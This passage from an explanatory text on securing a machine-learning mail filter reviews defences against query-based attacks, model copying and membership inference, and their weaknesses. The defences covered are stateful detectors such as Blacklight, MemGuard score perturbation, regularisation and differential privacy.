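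*Blacklight* (2020) found that the earlier detector caught only a small share of the queries in an attack, which left it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. Blacklight computes a set of short fingerprints for each query and compares them with those of queries from all users, so changing accounts doesn't help. It rejects matching queries instead of banning the account. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) credits it with reducing the success rate of leading attacks to as little as 0%. *Blacklight* estimates that the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the company cleared the stored fingerprints daily and the attacker waited for each reset.

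An attacker who knows about the detector can evade it without waiting. Feng and colleagues examined such defences in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). As *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) explains, their attack got round Blacklight by using its rejections as information. A rejection shows that two queries were too similar, so the attacker can make larger changes between queries until the detector accepts them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports evading Blacklight with another modified attack.

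The company could hide this signal from the attacker by returning the usual verdict and alerting an administrator privately. The attacker would then continue at his normal pace, so somebody would have to act on the alert quickly. False alarms are another problem. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* warns that harmless queries, such as stills from a security camera, can also resemble each other. In company mail, monthly invoices and newsletters do the same. The detector could ignore known senders and look for repeated messages from new ones.

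Detectors of this kind also catch some attempts to copy a model, because some copying methods make small changes to earlier queries. Other methods send varied, plausible queries with no obvious pattern. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore treats copying as a traffic-monitoring problem, because weak evidence from individual queries can add up.

### Altering the scores

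If users need confidence scores, the service can change them to mislead an attacker. *MemGuard* (2019) does this against membership inference. It looks for a small change to the scores that would make an attacker's classifier guess wrongly, and adds it with a calculated probability. The method limits how far the reported scores may move from the original ones and keeps the predicted class the same.

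*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) tested MemGuard on four data sets. Attacks that used confidence scores had correctly judged whether a record was in the training data between 59.9% and 92.6% of the time, and MemGuard reduced this to 50%, the same as guessing. But it gave no protection against attackers who ignored the scores. They can add noise to a record many times and count how often the predicted label stays the same. Labels for training records tend to withstand more noise, because training often moves the decision boundary away from those records. MemGuard's original evaluation missed this weakness because it didn't test attacks adapted to the defence.

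A similarity detector or a query limit could catch repeated noisy queries about one record, so these measures may work better together. MemGuard alone would add nothing to a mail filter that already hides its scores.

### Training that reveals less about each record

The company can also reduce how much of its training data the model memorises, most simply by preventing overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of that data. Jebreel and Sánchez retested Carlini and colleagues' attack on networks trained with standard methods for preventing overfitting (*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, 2026). The attack's true-positive rates are again measured at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

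| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on new pictures | Training pictures identified |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original attack's tests | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| More varied data and stronger regularisation | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| The same, starting from a pretrained network | 97.0% | 0.5% |

This protection did not reduce accuracy. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, the measures in the second row reduced the attack's success from 15.8% to 3.1% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Jebreel and Sánchez also suggest using the ratio of the loss on new data to the loss on training data as a warning sign. This ratio was 71 in the first row and 1.9 in the second. A company can calculate it without carrying out an attack.

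These rates are averages, which can hide great harm to a few people. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, measured the risk to individual pictures across 20,000 trained models. The attack identified about 4% of training pictures overall, but the most exposed one 99.9% of the time. Pictures with wrong labels and unusual content were among the most exposed. In the company's mail, the equivalent could be a confidential offer that somebody reported as spam by mistake.

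Differential privacy protects every record, including the most exposed. A training method M has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two sets of training data D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Let S be all the trained models that lead an attacker to answer "this record was in the training data". If the record was there, the probability on the left is his true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability on the right is his false-positive rate. Therefore

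true-positive rate ≤ exp(ε) · false-positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify a training record more than about 0.27% of the time. With ε = 8, the same calculation gives a limit of 298%, which rules out no attack at that false-positive rate.

For neural networks and logistic models, the usual method calculates at each training step how each example would change the weights. It scales down any change above a set limit, then adds the changes together and adds random noise. The limit stops any one example from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

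The noise added for differential privacy reduces accuracy. Aerni and colleagues report that getting more than 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with all training data kept private, required an ε above 100 million, which made the privacy guarantee meaningless. The five published defences they examined had been compared only with differentially private models below 80% accuracy. Those models did not use the best techniques, so the comparisons overstate how much accuracy is lost to differential privacy. Even with the best techniques, however, Aerni and colleagues consider an ε of 8 or less incompatible with high accuracy on this data. Starting from a model trained on public data gives a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

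Noise can still protect records when it is too weak for a useful guarantee. Aerni and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of the five defences and aimed them at the most exposed records. All five defences leaked far more than in their inventors' tests. A well-tuned noisy training method, with ε too large to be meaningful, protected records better at similar accuracy. The company would have to measure how much accuracy its own filter loses, since results for photographs may not apply to a linear model of mail.

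The guarantee is also weaker than it may seem. If an offer appears in ten training messages, its ε is ten times as large. Nightly retraining also increases ε, because an attacker can combine answers from several versions of the filter. Protection against poisoning weakens in the same way. With ε = 1, one message can have little effect, but the fraudster's 300 harmless messages together have an ε of 300, which is too large to meaningfully limit their effect.

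Differential privacy also does not stop an attacker from copying the model. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The resulting model reveals nothing about any training record, but an attacker can still recover all its weights from its answers.
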